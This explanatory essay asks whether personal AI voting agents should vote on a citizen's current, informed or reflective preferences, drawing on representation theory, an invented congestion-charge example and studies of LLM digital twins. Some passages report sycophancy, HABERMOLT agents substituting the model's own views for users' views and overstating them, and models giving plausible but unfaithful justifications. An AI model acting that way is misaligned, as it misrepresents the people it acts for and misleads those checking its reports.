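# Should a personal voting agent follow a citizen's current preferences or informed ones?

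## Personal voting agents and the instructions they could be given

A personal voting agent is software that casts or proposes votes for one citizen. The citizen tells it her views, or lets it learn them from her past votes and conversations, and it works out a yes or no for each ballot question. Recent designs use a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to read and write ordinary language, so the agent can process both a bill and the citizen's opinion of it. An elected politician, by contrast, acts for thousands of people at once, and a voting-advice website compares a visitor's answers with parties' positions but leaves the voting to her.

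Anyone who builds a personal voting agent has to decide whether it should vote as the citizen would today, mistakes included, as she would if she knew the relevant facts, or as she would if she had thought the matter over. These instructions lead to the same vote when she already knows the facts and has settled views, but may lead to different votes when she is mistaken. Political theorists have argued about a similar choice for elected representatives since the eighteenth century, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

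### Who has proposed such agents

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which citizens would take part in many more decisions through software agents that represent them. In the Toulouse doctoral dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Parties and candidates offer bundles of policies, so a voter who likes a party's plan for pensions must also accept its plan for forests. The bundle spares her the work of judging every policy separately. Hidalgo's agents would do that work for her, so she could have a say on both issues without studying either.

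*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from *Rewiring Democracy* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes an AI proxy that learns a citizen's views over time. The proxy need not consult her on a new ballot question if her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, but it asks her if it cannot determine her position with confidence. Schneier and Sanders suggest that, with such proxies, a ballot could hold hundreds of items and a vote need not be a plain yes or no. They also imagine a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote on bills, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most.

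Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, makes the boldest version of the proposal. Every citizen would have one agent as her political delegate, and the whole swarm of agents would vote on each piece of legislation, each following its owner's preferences. The owner decides how much freedom to give it and when to step in. (Lavi credits the 2018 idea to Gudiño, while Gudiño-Rosero's own dissertation credits Hidalgo.)

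None of these proposals has been used in a binding vote. The AI Frontiers excerpt presents advice on how to vote as a nearer prospect than the authority to vote, which it treats as far more speculative. Lavi makes her model conditional on fixing bias, security failures and the tendency of language models to invent facts. She adds that somebody with central power would have to set the system up and then give that power away, a political obstacle that better technology would not remove. Gudiño-Rosero has built and tested digital twins, which are software models of particular people, on data from volunteers in a Brazilian online experiment, but offers them as building blocks rather than a complete architecture. Today, citizens can use the questionnaire website and, informally, any general-purpose chatbot if they describe their politics to it.

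None of these authors quite settles which instruction the agent should follow. Lavi wants it to vote by its owner's preferences, but she also compares it to a lawyer who brings expertise to the client's "interests and preferences", and people hire lawyers partly to learn when what they want to do is a mistake. Schneier and Sanders would train the proxy on a citizen's "wants, needs, beliefs, ethics, and political preferences", which can conflict on a single ballot question. Gudiño-Rosero checks the twins against the choices participants made, so the standard in practice is imitation, but describes them as combining those past choices with relevant political context. Gudiño-Rosero leaves open what should happen when the context undercuts the choice.

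### Delegates and trustees

A representative can act as a delegate, who votes as the people they represent want, or as a trustee, who votes by their own judgment of what is best.

Burke made the most famous case for the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774. Bristol had just elected two members of Parliament, Burke and a colleague who had told the voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs, and who seemed to accept that they could bind him by instructions. Burke spoke after he had won, so he had no votes to gain by agreeing.

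Burke agreed that a representative should stay in close touch with his constituents, give their wishes great weight and always put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative should not give up his judgment to them, and he gave four reasons. First, he said that a representative's judgment and conscience come from neither the voters nor the law, but are a trust from Providence, and that he will have to answer for abusing them. Second, he held that government is a matter of reason. If it were a matter of will, he said, the voters' will ought to prevail, but people who reason together hear the arguments before they decide. Binding instructions put the decision before the debate and leave it to people who may be three hundred miles away. Third, he saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. If Bristol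 formed a hasty opinion plainly opposed to the good of everyone else, its member should not act on it. Fourth, he held that such mandates were unknown to English law.

The editor's foreword to Econlib's edition of Burke's *Miscellaneous Writings* states a point that the speech only implies, that the member judges better partly because he sits at the centre of government, where the knowledge is. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, the starting point for most modern discussion, found a further assumption. Burke treats an interest as objective and "unattached", meaning that it can be discovered without asking the people who have it. Without that assumption, it is much harder to explain how a member could know the good of Bristol better than its people do.

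James Madison is usually classed as a supporter of the delegate conception, but the label fits him poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* names him as a leading exponent of that conception, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which applies the distinction between delegates and trustees to language models, quotes him on the "delegation" of government to a small number of elected citizens. Delegation in that passage means handing over power, and Madison does not add that those who receive it must obey. In the same essay, *Federalist* No. 10, he hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views" and speak for the public good better than the people could themselves. He trusted representatives less than Burke did, warning that enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm and that a constitution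 has to work when they are not.

Pitkin thought that neither model could be right as it stands. Her example involves one principal, as a personal voting agent does. Somebody attends a financial conference as the representative of Jones, who has no head for figures. Faced with a decision there, Jones would panic at the numbers and probably choose badly, and surely his representative has no duty to do the same. So even for a single person, representation is different from imitation. But a representative who regularly ignores what people want is hardly representing them either. Pitkin concluded that a representative may depart from constituents' wishes, but should not be persistently at odds with them without good reason in terms of their interest, and owes them an explanation of why their wishes and their interest conflict.

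According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that theorists should protect two kinds of autonomy, the representative's freedom to decide and the citizens' capacity to authorize the representative and hold them to account, and should preserve the tension between the two. She uses objective interests to judge when someone has breached either autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never adequately specified how to identify those interests, which is the same weakness she had found in Burke.

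More recently, Rehfeld (2009) argued in *Representation Rethought* that the choice between trustee and delegate conflates three questions: whether the representative seeks the good of the whole or that of the constituents, whose judgment decides what serves that good, and how far the representative responds to sanctions, such as the threat of losing the next election. Each question has two extreme answers, which gives eight types of representative instead of two. Burke's trustee seeks the good of the whole, uses his own judgment and pays little attention to sanctions. Madison's lawmaker also seeks the good of the whole and uses his own judgment, but he responds to sanctions, since Madison wanted good judgment kept under the threat of removal.

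Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, replied that theorists should drop the "trustee" concept in favour of a selection model. In this model, voters choose, and when necessary replace, "gyroscopic" representatives, who rely mainly on their own judgment and respond little to sanctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this works only if representatives already have their own reasons for doing what the voters want. Choosing them carefully then achieves more than monitoring them afterwards. Accountability consists mostly of representatives explaining themselves, either one-way, as when a supreme court publishes its opinions, or in an exchange where both sides ask questions and find out whether they still agree. Mansbridge accepted that real systems mix selection and sanctions. She also wanted theorists to study the relationship between representatives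 and constituents, and the wider system around it, whereas Rehfeld had classified individual representatives.

Rehfeld (2011), in *The Concepts of Representation*, answered that the disagreement was mainly conceptual, and that the lack of living examples of some of his types was no objection to describing them. This point was minor for legislators but matters more for software, because a designer can build a type of representative that no electorate has ever produced.

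### Five possible targets

The word "trustee" has changed meaning between politics and computing. Burke's trustee sought the good of the nation. When Fulay and colleagues prompt a language model to act as a trustee, it estimates which vote would be better for the voter's own welfare in the short and long term. Neither trustee does what many people mean when they say an agent should follow a citizen's informed preferences, so it helps to give each of these three targets its own name.

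The mirrored vote is the vote the citizen would cast now, with her present beliefs and values. Software has to predict it, usually from her past statements and choices, but asking her is a simple way to test the prediction.

A citizen's informed vote is the vote she would cast if she had the same values and accurate, sufficient information. The information effect is the difference between a reported preference and the estimated informed one, for a single person or a whole public. Researchers can observe an informed vote directly only if the citizen learns the facts, so they either estimate it statistically or study people who do learn them. A deliberative poll, for example, surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it.

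The reflective vote is the one she would cast if she were informed and had also reconsidered her values. The informed and reflective votes are both what philosophers call idealizations, because they replace a person's actual preferences with those she would have under improved conditions. The reflective vote is harder to define precisely, since she either knows a fact or doesn't, but reconsidering her values has no obvious end.

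The interest-based vote is the one estimated to be best for the citizen's own welfare, whether or not she would choose it. Fulay and colleagues' trustee computes this vote. Estimating her welfare requires a view of what makes a life go well, which may have come from someone else.

Finally, the agent could vote by its own judgment of the common good. Of the five targets, only this one makes the agent a trustee in Burke's sense, because it is the only one that has the agent consider everyone's good and not just the citizen's. If the agent is a language model, its judgment is likely to be close to the model default, the position the model takes on an issue when it has no citizen to represent.

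The informed vote is closer to the mirrored vote than the word "trustee" suggests. Its designers intend it to remain the citizen's own vote, because it corrects her factual errors but still follows her values. If she learns the facts and still votes the other way, the agent was wrong. The same disagreement would not show that an interest-based vote was wrong, because its standard is her welfare, and her considered refusal does not change the estimate of that. The interest-based vote is therefore the most open to the charge of paternalism, which means overriding or replacing a person's choice for that person's own good. A vote for the common good against her wishes is open to a different objection, that it uses her vote to serve somebody else's idea of what the country needs and doesn't even claim to be for her good.

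### A worked case: the congestion charge

Suppose a city holds a referendum on a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre. Marta, who drives to work and would have to pay, opposes it. She would like better buses, mainly for neighbours who cannot drive, but she believes the money will go into the city's general budget. She is wrong, because the ordinance reserves the revenue for buses.

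A crude model of her choice needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the revenue reaches the buses, *B* the value of better buses and *C* the cost of the charge, both on the same arbitrary scale. The score is

*p* × *B* − *C*

and the vote is yes if the score is above zero. Each target fills in the three quantities differently. All the numbers below are invented.

| Target | *p* | *B* | *C* | Score | Vote |
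|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored vote | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | −3.40 | No |
| Informed vote | 0.95 | 6 | 4 | +1.70 | Yes |
| Reflective vote | 0.95 | 6 | 7 | −1.30 | No |
| Interest-based vote | 0.95 | 1 | 3 | −2.05 | No |
| Agent's judgment of the common good | 0.95 | 8 | 5 | +2.60 | Yes |

The mirrored vote uses Marta's current views unchanged. The informed vote corrects only *p*, which is enough to change her no to a yes. For the reflective vote, suppose that she thinks about care workers on night shifts who have to drive in, and decides that she had given their burden too little weight. *C* rises, and she opposes the charge again. (Another person's reflection might well have the opposite effect.) The interest-based vote counts only what happens to Marta. *B* shrinks because she drives and would gain little from better buses. *C* falls slightly too, because part of her objection was a dislike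 of paying to use a public road, which the agent does not count as a loss of welfare. For the common-good vote, the agent uses its own estimates for everyone who lives or works in the city.

Correcting Marta's mistake in the second row changes her vote only because so much of her decision depended on it. With *B* at 6 and *C* at 4, she favours the charge once *p* exceeds two thirds. Had *C* been 6, the score would have been −0.3 even with the accurate figure, and her informed vote would still have been no. An agent that has heard her complain about the general budget can identify one of her reasons, but it still has to find out or guess whether she would change her vote if that reason no longer applied.

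Marta's informed vote here also goes against her own interest, because she cares about her neighbours and would accept a loss for them. A designer who assumed that informed people vote for whatever benefits them would have had the agent vote no, which is also the mirrored vote. Three of the five targets give a no, each for a different reason, so an auditor who saw only Marta's voting record could not tell which instruction her agent had followed.

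### Which of Burke's reasons apply to software

Burke represented a whole city in an assembly of several hundred members. A personal voting agent represents one citizen, votes without debating anyone and never stands for election, but some of Burke's reasons still apply to it.

The appeal to conscience does not apply to a voting agent. A member of Parliament may refuse to surrender his judgment because it is his and because he will have to answer for it. Any judgment a language model has comes from the company that trained it and the text the company used, so Marta has no reason to defer to it out of respect for its integrity. Of Pitkin's two autonomies, only the citizen's still needs protection. The point about English law does not apply either, because it concerned what constituents may demand of a member, and Marta is an elector.

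That difference also weakens the argument from the general good. Burke objected to a member using a seat in the nation's Parliament for Bristol alone. Nothing in his speech suggests that someone should have cast the electors' own votes for them in the nation's interest. Lavi's model complicates this, because citizens who vote on every law take over part of a legislator's work, and arguably part of the duty to consider other people. But that duty would then be Marta's, and her agent can help her meet it by estimating the effects on others accurately and weighing them as she would. Letting agents vote by their own view of the common good also raises a practical concern. Burke's colleagues brought several hundred separate judgments to a debate, but if a million citizens used such agents, all built on one language model, that model's default view would count a million times.

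Burke's argument that discussion should come before decision partly applies to voting agents. Marta made up her mind about the charge before she had read the ordinance, and an agent that mirrors her fixes her vote at that point, much as a mandate from Bristol would have fixed Burke's, even though the agent can process the text she has not read. Electors three hundred miles from Westminster could not follow a debate and send word in time, so a member who had heard it had to decide for them. An agent, however, can send Marta one line about the bus fund and ask her again within the minute. Burke's argument therefore supports informing her vote much more than it supports deciding for her. The case for deciding on a voter's behalf would regain most of its force in the legislature of proxies that the AI Frontiers excerpt imagines, where agents would exchange arguments that their owners never heard.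 It also regains some force on a ballot with hundreds of items, because Marta will not answer hundreds of messages, and for the ones she skips the agent must either mirror her or estimate what she would think if she knew more.

Burke ended by telling the voters that they did not want a flatterer, and his point applies almost unchanged to software. Fulay and colleagues connect the delegate design with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. An agent that casts Marta's no vote without mentioning the bus fund does exactly what she asked but leaves her as misinformed as before.

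Bristol's voters could remove Burke, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there when he saw that he would lose. Marta can overrule her agent or switch it off, and Lavi wants owners to have that control at all times. But software has no career to protect, so the threat of removal works, if at all, on the company that sells it. Marta would also have to notice a bad vote first. Because these sanctions are weak, she has to rely mostly on what Mansbridge called selection, which is also difficult. A voter can check a candidate's record and character for signs that the candidate already wants what she wants, but an agent's aims come from its training and instructions, which few citizens can examine.

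That leaves giving an account, where Pitkin's rule is easier to apply to software than to politicians. Whenever the agent would vote differently from how Marta would vote now, it should tell her why, in a form she can dispute. An agent with one principal can explain every vote in advance, which no member of Parliament could do for every constituent. But the reason given must be the one that actually produced the vote, and language models can write a plausible justification for almost anything. For the congestion charge, the account would be one sentence about where the revenue goes, which Marta could check against the ordinance.

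## Voting as the citizen would vote now

Designers of an agent that mirrors Marta usually work in four steps. They collect evidence of her views, such as questionnaire answers, her writing, past votes or an interview transcript. They either put this evidence into a language model's prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of people's choices. They give the model ballot questions she has not answered and take its outputs as her votes. Finally, they ask her the same questions and count how often her answers match the predictions.

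### How well the predictions match

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo followed these steps with data from Brazucracia, the Brazilian online experiment behind Gudiño-Rosero's digital twins. During the 2022 presidential election, volunteers picked the policy they preferred from pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The dataset contains 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each, along with their age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

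The researchers turned each choice into a short text. One describes a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro who preferred action against tax evasion to more privatisation. They included each text in the training data twice, once with the policies in each order, because language models tend to favour an option based on its position. They fine-tuned six models on half the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2, got 76.7% right and most of the others got about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

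The researchers also compared the models with a harder benchmark, the "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got between 65% and 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. This result matters more for augmented democracy, which is meant to split such bundles of proposals.

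However, the models had seen only the participants' demographics and none of their choices, so 76.7% measures how well a model predicts the choices of somebody of Marta's age, education and politics. Choosing between two policies also differs from voting on a bill, because a participant who disliked both still had to pick one. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the policies was reversed. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models are not ready for full systems of augmented democracy.

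Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) came closer to a personal agent in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then prompted a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the study) with different evidence about each person and had it predict answers they had left out of the prompt.

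| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics made an agent about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most popular answer. Interviews helped much more, although they contained the answer to only about one question in ten. For another four in ten, they contained evidence the model could use to infer the answer. These percentages are not comparable with the Brazilian ones, because random guessing gets 35% of the survey questions right and 50% of the Brazilian pairs.

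People often quote a figure of 85% from the first version of this study. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means 85% of the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers, not 85% agreement. On that scale, the best prompt in the revised version reaches about 92%. But how often an agent votes as the citizen would depends on raw agreement. If ballot items behaved like these survey questions, the agent would cast about 27 of every hundred votes differently than Marta would.

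### Faithfulness to the outcome

Counting matches treats every mismatch as equally bad. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) instead proposes that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached had she taken part herself. The paper first considers requiring a clone, an agent with the same probability as the person of saying any given thing in any given situation. This test is unnecessarily strict about turns of phrase that have no effect on the decision, but it is not strict enough for a process with several rounds, where small errors can compound.

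Their measure, in slightly simplified notation, is

*D* = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π\*, E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ )

π\* is how the participants behave, and π̃ is how they behave when agents replace some or all of them. τ is the decision mechanism, such as a majority vote, and ω is the outcome it produces. *Q* gives each participant's payoff from that outcome, E is the average over chance, and *L* measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. The maximum is over mechanisms and payoffs, so it is reached where the substitution makes the most difference. When *D* is zero, the agents represent their principals perfectly.

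For the congestion charge, this means that an agent needs to reproduce Marta's no vote but not her reasons. But under this definition, an agent that tossed a coin for Marta would score nearly perfectly if the citywide majority vote were the only mechanism in the test, because one vote among half a million almost never changes the result. To catch such an agent, a test designer has to include mechanisms in which her vote could be decisive, or replace many voters with agents at once.

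Jarrett and colleagues trained agents to criticise draft consensus statements on people's behalf. They used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who wrote opinions on a political question in groups of three to five. A language model drafted a consensus statement for each group, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. When the researchers replaced one person's criticism with one from their weakest agent, the resulting statements scored only 13 points below the ceiling in another model's comparison with the originals. When they replaced everyone's, the gap was 30 points. The researchers suspect that the drafting model ignores outlying criticisms.

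With fine-tuned agents, participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. But another model produced that estimate, and no participant rated the new statements. The agents also had each person's written opinion to work from, which is much more than a voting agent would usually have on a new bill. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for testing decision procedures in simulation, and explicitly not for replacing accountable people. They add that the agents learn to imitate people rather than to be accurate, so they inherit those people's biases.

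### The case for mirroring

That inheritance also makes mirroring attractive. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) list values that democratic institutions serve apart from producing good decisions. One is equality, since every citizen has a right to contribute equally to the control of political power. Another is authorisation, since those who act for citizens get their power from them. If citizens are to have voting agents, both values support mirroring, though Lazar and Manuali do not make this argument and doubt that citizens should have such agents at all.

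An agent that casts the vote Marta would have cast uses only the authority she gave it. Like officials at a polling station, it does not check whether she has read the ordinance. An agent that corrected factual errors would change her vote but not her well-informed neighbour's. There may be good reasons to do that, but they need an argument, whereas an agent that follows current preferences leaves both votes unchanged.

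This equality holds only if the agent is equally accurate for everyone. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without, even after the researchers balanced the group sizes. A conservative with such an agent has, in effect, a less reliable vote than a liberal. Giving the model more information about each person seems to narrow the gap. Park and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the model had only demographic data. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the model also had interviews and survey answers, which equals the difference in how consistently those groups answered on two occasions.

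The other advantage of a mirror is that Marta can check it against her own answers without understanding how it works, which she cannot do with an informed vote while she is still uninformed. With enough checks, a designer can also test whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. According to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Small and colleagues found in 2023 that language models given a person's earlier votes on policy statements predicted further votes accurately and with good calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. When an agent is well calibrated, low confidence is a usable warning that its prediction may be wrong.

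### Which current preference?

This assumes that Marta has a current preference for the agent to match. Suppose she says she would gladly pay more for buses, but she voted against a bus levy last year, and a model given her interview predicts that she would support the next one. Her revealed preference conflicts with her stated and predicted ones, and "vote as I would vote now" does not specify which the agent should follow. The secret ballot adds to the difficulty, because a designer can seldom observe how she voted and has to rely on what she reports.

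Park and colleagues have some evidence on the gap between what people say and what they do. Their participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of their choices were off by an average of 0.27 when based on demographics and 0.29 when based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. Two hours of self-description, which had greatly improved predictions of attitudes, did not help here. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change. Voting requires little sacrifice and may be closer to answering a survey than to sharing money. Still, if Marta would have to pay a charge herself, her statement that she would gladly pay it deserves some doubt.

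Stated preferences also change over time. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that their attitudes correlated only weakly from one round to the next. He argued that many had no real attitude on an issue and answered more or less at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, attributed the instability instead to people's conflicting views. They argued that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are on their minds at that moment, so a small change in the questionnaire can bring other ideas to mind and change the answer. Zaller (1990) had earlier found, in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, that reframing the question changed the pattern of support in two of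 four issue areas.

The two explanations call for different behaviour from an agent. If Converse is right about Marta and some bill, she has no preference for the agent to mirror, and a confident prediction only reproduces noise. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the agent can mirror her views, but they are mixed. Suppose that she would say yes on 60% of days and no on the rest. To match her as often as possible, an agent should always vote yes, which would be right 60% of the time. An agent that votes yes with a probability of 60% would match her only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if a million citizens each have the same 60–40 split, agents that always vote yes turn a 60–40 result into a unanimous one, while agents that vote yes with a probability of 60% preserve it.

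Even if each agent predicts its own citizen's vote as accurately as possible, the agents together can distort the result. Park and colleagues observed this kind of distortion in predicted answers, which varied less than participants' real ones. Answers predicted from demographics varied 70% as much, and those predicted from interviews and surveys varied 87% as much.

Some preferences are still stable. In a later essay, Zaller accepted that his 1992 book had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape, and he recognized "issue publics", groups of people who care about a particular issue. Marta may belong to one for transport, so her agent may match her views on transport quite well. It will do worst on the many bills she has never thought about.

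### Preferences that would have changed

Lazar and Manuali object that voting agents treat people's preferences "as fundamentally static". The designs they reviewed, including those of Gudiño and Jarrett, extrapolate from what a person said at the start and don't let her update it. They think a design with several rounds could solve this. It probably could, but it would take more of Marta's time.

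They consider it a more fundamental problem that an agent debating in Marta's place takes away her chance to deal with people who disagree with her, which is partly how people change their political preferences. They think this exchange has value beyond the better-considered opinions it produces, because seeing a matter from an opponent's side and compromising is part of how a public forms a shared will, and because it helps the losing side accept the result.

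How much this counts against mirroring depends on what the agent replaces. Many citizens now vote on referendums without discussing them with an opponent, and they would lose little by using an agent. Citizens would lose more if an agent took their place in an assembly or a neighbourhood meeting. The objection also applies to an agent that computes an informed vote without involving its owner, since she misses the exchange either way. A problem specific to mirroring is that if the agent spares Marta from thinking about politics, she stops producing fresh evidence of what she thinks. After a few years, the agent may be voting on views she no longer holds.

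### HABERMOLT

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a website of the same name, where members of the public have such agents deliberate for them, mostly while the users are away. The agents propose and rank statements for a group to adopt, which is close to voting, though their decisions are not binding. When the paper was written, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

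A user's agent interviews her in a casual chat and records what it judges worth keeping in a plain text memory that it uses in every deliberation. At intervals she sets, a "heartbeat" wakes the agent to look through the open deliberations and join those for which it judges its memory sufficient. In each one, it writes a short opinion in her name, ranks the candidate statements, and may add one of its own. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, then picks the winner. The user can also send her agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about that topic.

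The citizen can edit everything afterwards, including the memory, the opinions and the rankings, and the site immediately recalculates the result. She may not know what her agent has joined, so a weekly email shows her one of its recent actions. A language model uses her stored memory to pick the action that seems most likely to misrepresent her.

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether opinions written from memory represent users as well as those written after an interview on the topic. They measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to one another, using software that converts each text into a list of numbers roughly capturing what it is about and then compares the lists. The highest possible score is 1. The 766 opinions written from memory had a mean similarity of 0.745, and the 33 written after a topic interview had a mean of 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of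 54 opinions from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive either.

The researchers take this as a hint that the model is expressing its own view of a topic in place of the user's. That is plausible, but similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation, and they call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithfulness. People who join an experimental site built by AI researchers may really agree about AI governance, so similar opinions could be accurate. Two texts can also support opposite votes while sharing most of their vocabulary, or support the same vote in quite different words. The two conditions also didn't have the same users. The 33 opinions came from people who cared enough about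 a topic to complete an interview on it, and who may have held more distinctive views to begin with. A direct test would have the agent write an opinion from memory, then ask the same user what she thinks and compare the two.

Users' corrections come closest to that test. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and colleagues also examined 15 complaints in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them sent after a one-off email that pointed out risky actions. Some users thought their position was overstated and changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a consideration that the agent had left out. One could not understand the opinion written in their name and asked for simpler language.

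The overstatement may come partly from the prompt, which requires the agent to open with a clear claim and forbids it from using "however" and other hedges or presenting both sides. These rules are a reasonable way to prevent bland text, but they keep the agent from accurately stating the opinion of a user who is ambivalent, as Zaller and Feldman think most people are.

Even when users tried to correct the agent, they did not always succeed. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. The site also has no way to distinguish a user who is correcting the agent from one who has changed her mind. The difference matters for an agent meant to reflect her current views, because only a correction shows that the agent misstated her view at the time. Edits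 that reach the agent's memory affect only future opinions, so the user has to find and fix the old ones herself.

### When there is nothing to mirror

Marta has views on buses, but suppose the ballot also includes a measure to change how the city depreciates its water mains. An agent with a calibrated model might give her a 50% chance of voting yes. That could be because the agent lacks evidence about her, because she is torn, or because she has no opinion. More data will help only if the agent lacks evidence. If she has no opinion, the agent can abstain, ask her, or use the model to choose a vote for her.

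Abstaining is the most faithful option, since a citizen with no view might well have left that question blank. HABERMOLT's prompt instructs the agent to state that it has no clear position if the profile gives no signal, although the near-identical openings suggest that this may not always be enough. On a ballot with hundreds of items, however, most of Marta's votes would go uncast, leaving the decisions to people who have opinions on matters such as water mains. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, reports that AI representatives for people likely to abstain can make the outcome more representative, especially under proportional voting rules. But a more representative outcome does not show that any particular abstainer had the preference her agent expressed.

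Asking the citizen respects her authority, but if Zaller and Feldman are right, the agent's wording of the question will partly create her answer. Asking also takes time she wanted the agent to save.

When the agent fills a gap in Marta's preferences, it still appears to mirror her but no longer does. Park and colleagues compared predictions from demographics with those of a model that had no information about the person at all. The two agreed 75% of the time, while the demographic predictions agreed with the actual person only 61% of the time. So the gap is filled largely by the model's default, which may have political leanings. HABERMOLT avoids this in one case. When someone adds a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent next looks at it, which is arbitrary but favours nobody's politics. A yes-or-no ballot has no middle position except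 a blank. A designer who insists on casting a vote there has to base it on something other than Marta's current preference, and an estimate of what she would think if she knew about water mains is at least as justifiable a basis as the model's default.

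## Estimating an informed vote from survey data

Long before anyone proposed a personal voting agent, political scientists were estimating how people would vote if they knew more. They compare well-informed and badly informed people who are otherwise alike, and assume that the badly informed would vote as the well-informed do if they learned more. This requires only an opinion survey that includes a short political quiz. But they developed the method to study whole electorates, and an agent would have to apply it to one citizen.

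The political scientist Larry Bartels wrote *Uninformed votes* (1996) to test two reassuring ideas about ignorant voters. One was that they can use shortcuts to vote as if they were fully informed, and the other was that, if the shortcuts fail, individual mistakes cancel out across a mass electorate. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels later discussed an example of a shortcut. Samuel Popkin, another political scientist, thought a voter could easily test whether a candidate understood her problems by looking at his familiarity with her culture. Gerald Ford had shown his unfamiliarity with Mexican American culture by trying to eat a tamale without removing the husk. Bartels had no idea whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude that Ford cared less about them than Ronald Reagan did, and he thought Popkin had no idea either. Judging the shortcut requires an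 estimate of how the same voters would have voted with full information.

### How the regression works

Some survey researchers use a simpler method. They ask questions hard enough that uninformed people say "don't know", and count only the other answers. In *The case for modelled democracy* (2022), the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij repeats the political scientist Scott Althaus's objection that the people who drop out come mostly from certain demographic groups, so those who remain may not share the needs and values of those who are excluded. The regression method, which Althaus used in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), keeps everyone in the sample and simulates a change only in how much they know.

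Researchers ask people which policies they favour, record characteristics such as age, income, education and party, and give them a quiz. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, outlines the method and gives examples of quiz questions, such as how many senators each state has. The researchers then fit a regression, an equation that describes how the probability of supporting a policy varies with the quiz score and the other characteristics. Finally, they recalculate each person's probability using the highest possible score and leaving the other characteristics unchanged. The average of these new probabilities is the estimate of informed public opinion. Subtracting reported opinion from it gives the information effect.

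With a single demographic characteristic, *X*, the equation is

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *d*(*K* × *X*)

*P* is the probability that a person supports the policy, and *K* is her quiz score. The researchers estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the survey. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It can be any number, and the formula *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns it back into a probability. Real models include many more characteristics. (Bartels used probit, a close relative of this equation, but the steps are the same.)

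Suppose a survey about the congestion charge includes a six-question quiz, and *K* is the number of right answers. *X* is 1 for people who drive to work and 0 for everyone else. The numbers are again invented. For people who do not drive to work, the log-odds of supporting the charge are −0.9 + 0.3*K*. Someone with two right answers has log-odds of −0.3, or a 43% chance of supporting it. Raising her score to six gives log-odds of +0.9, or 71%.

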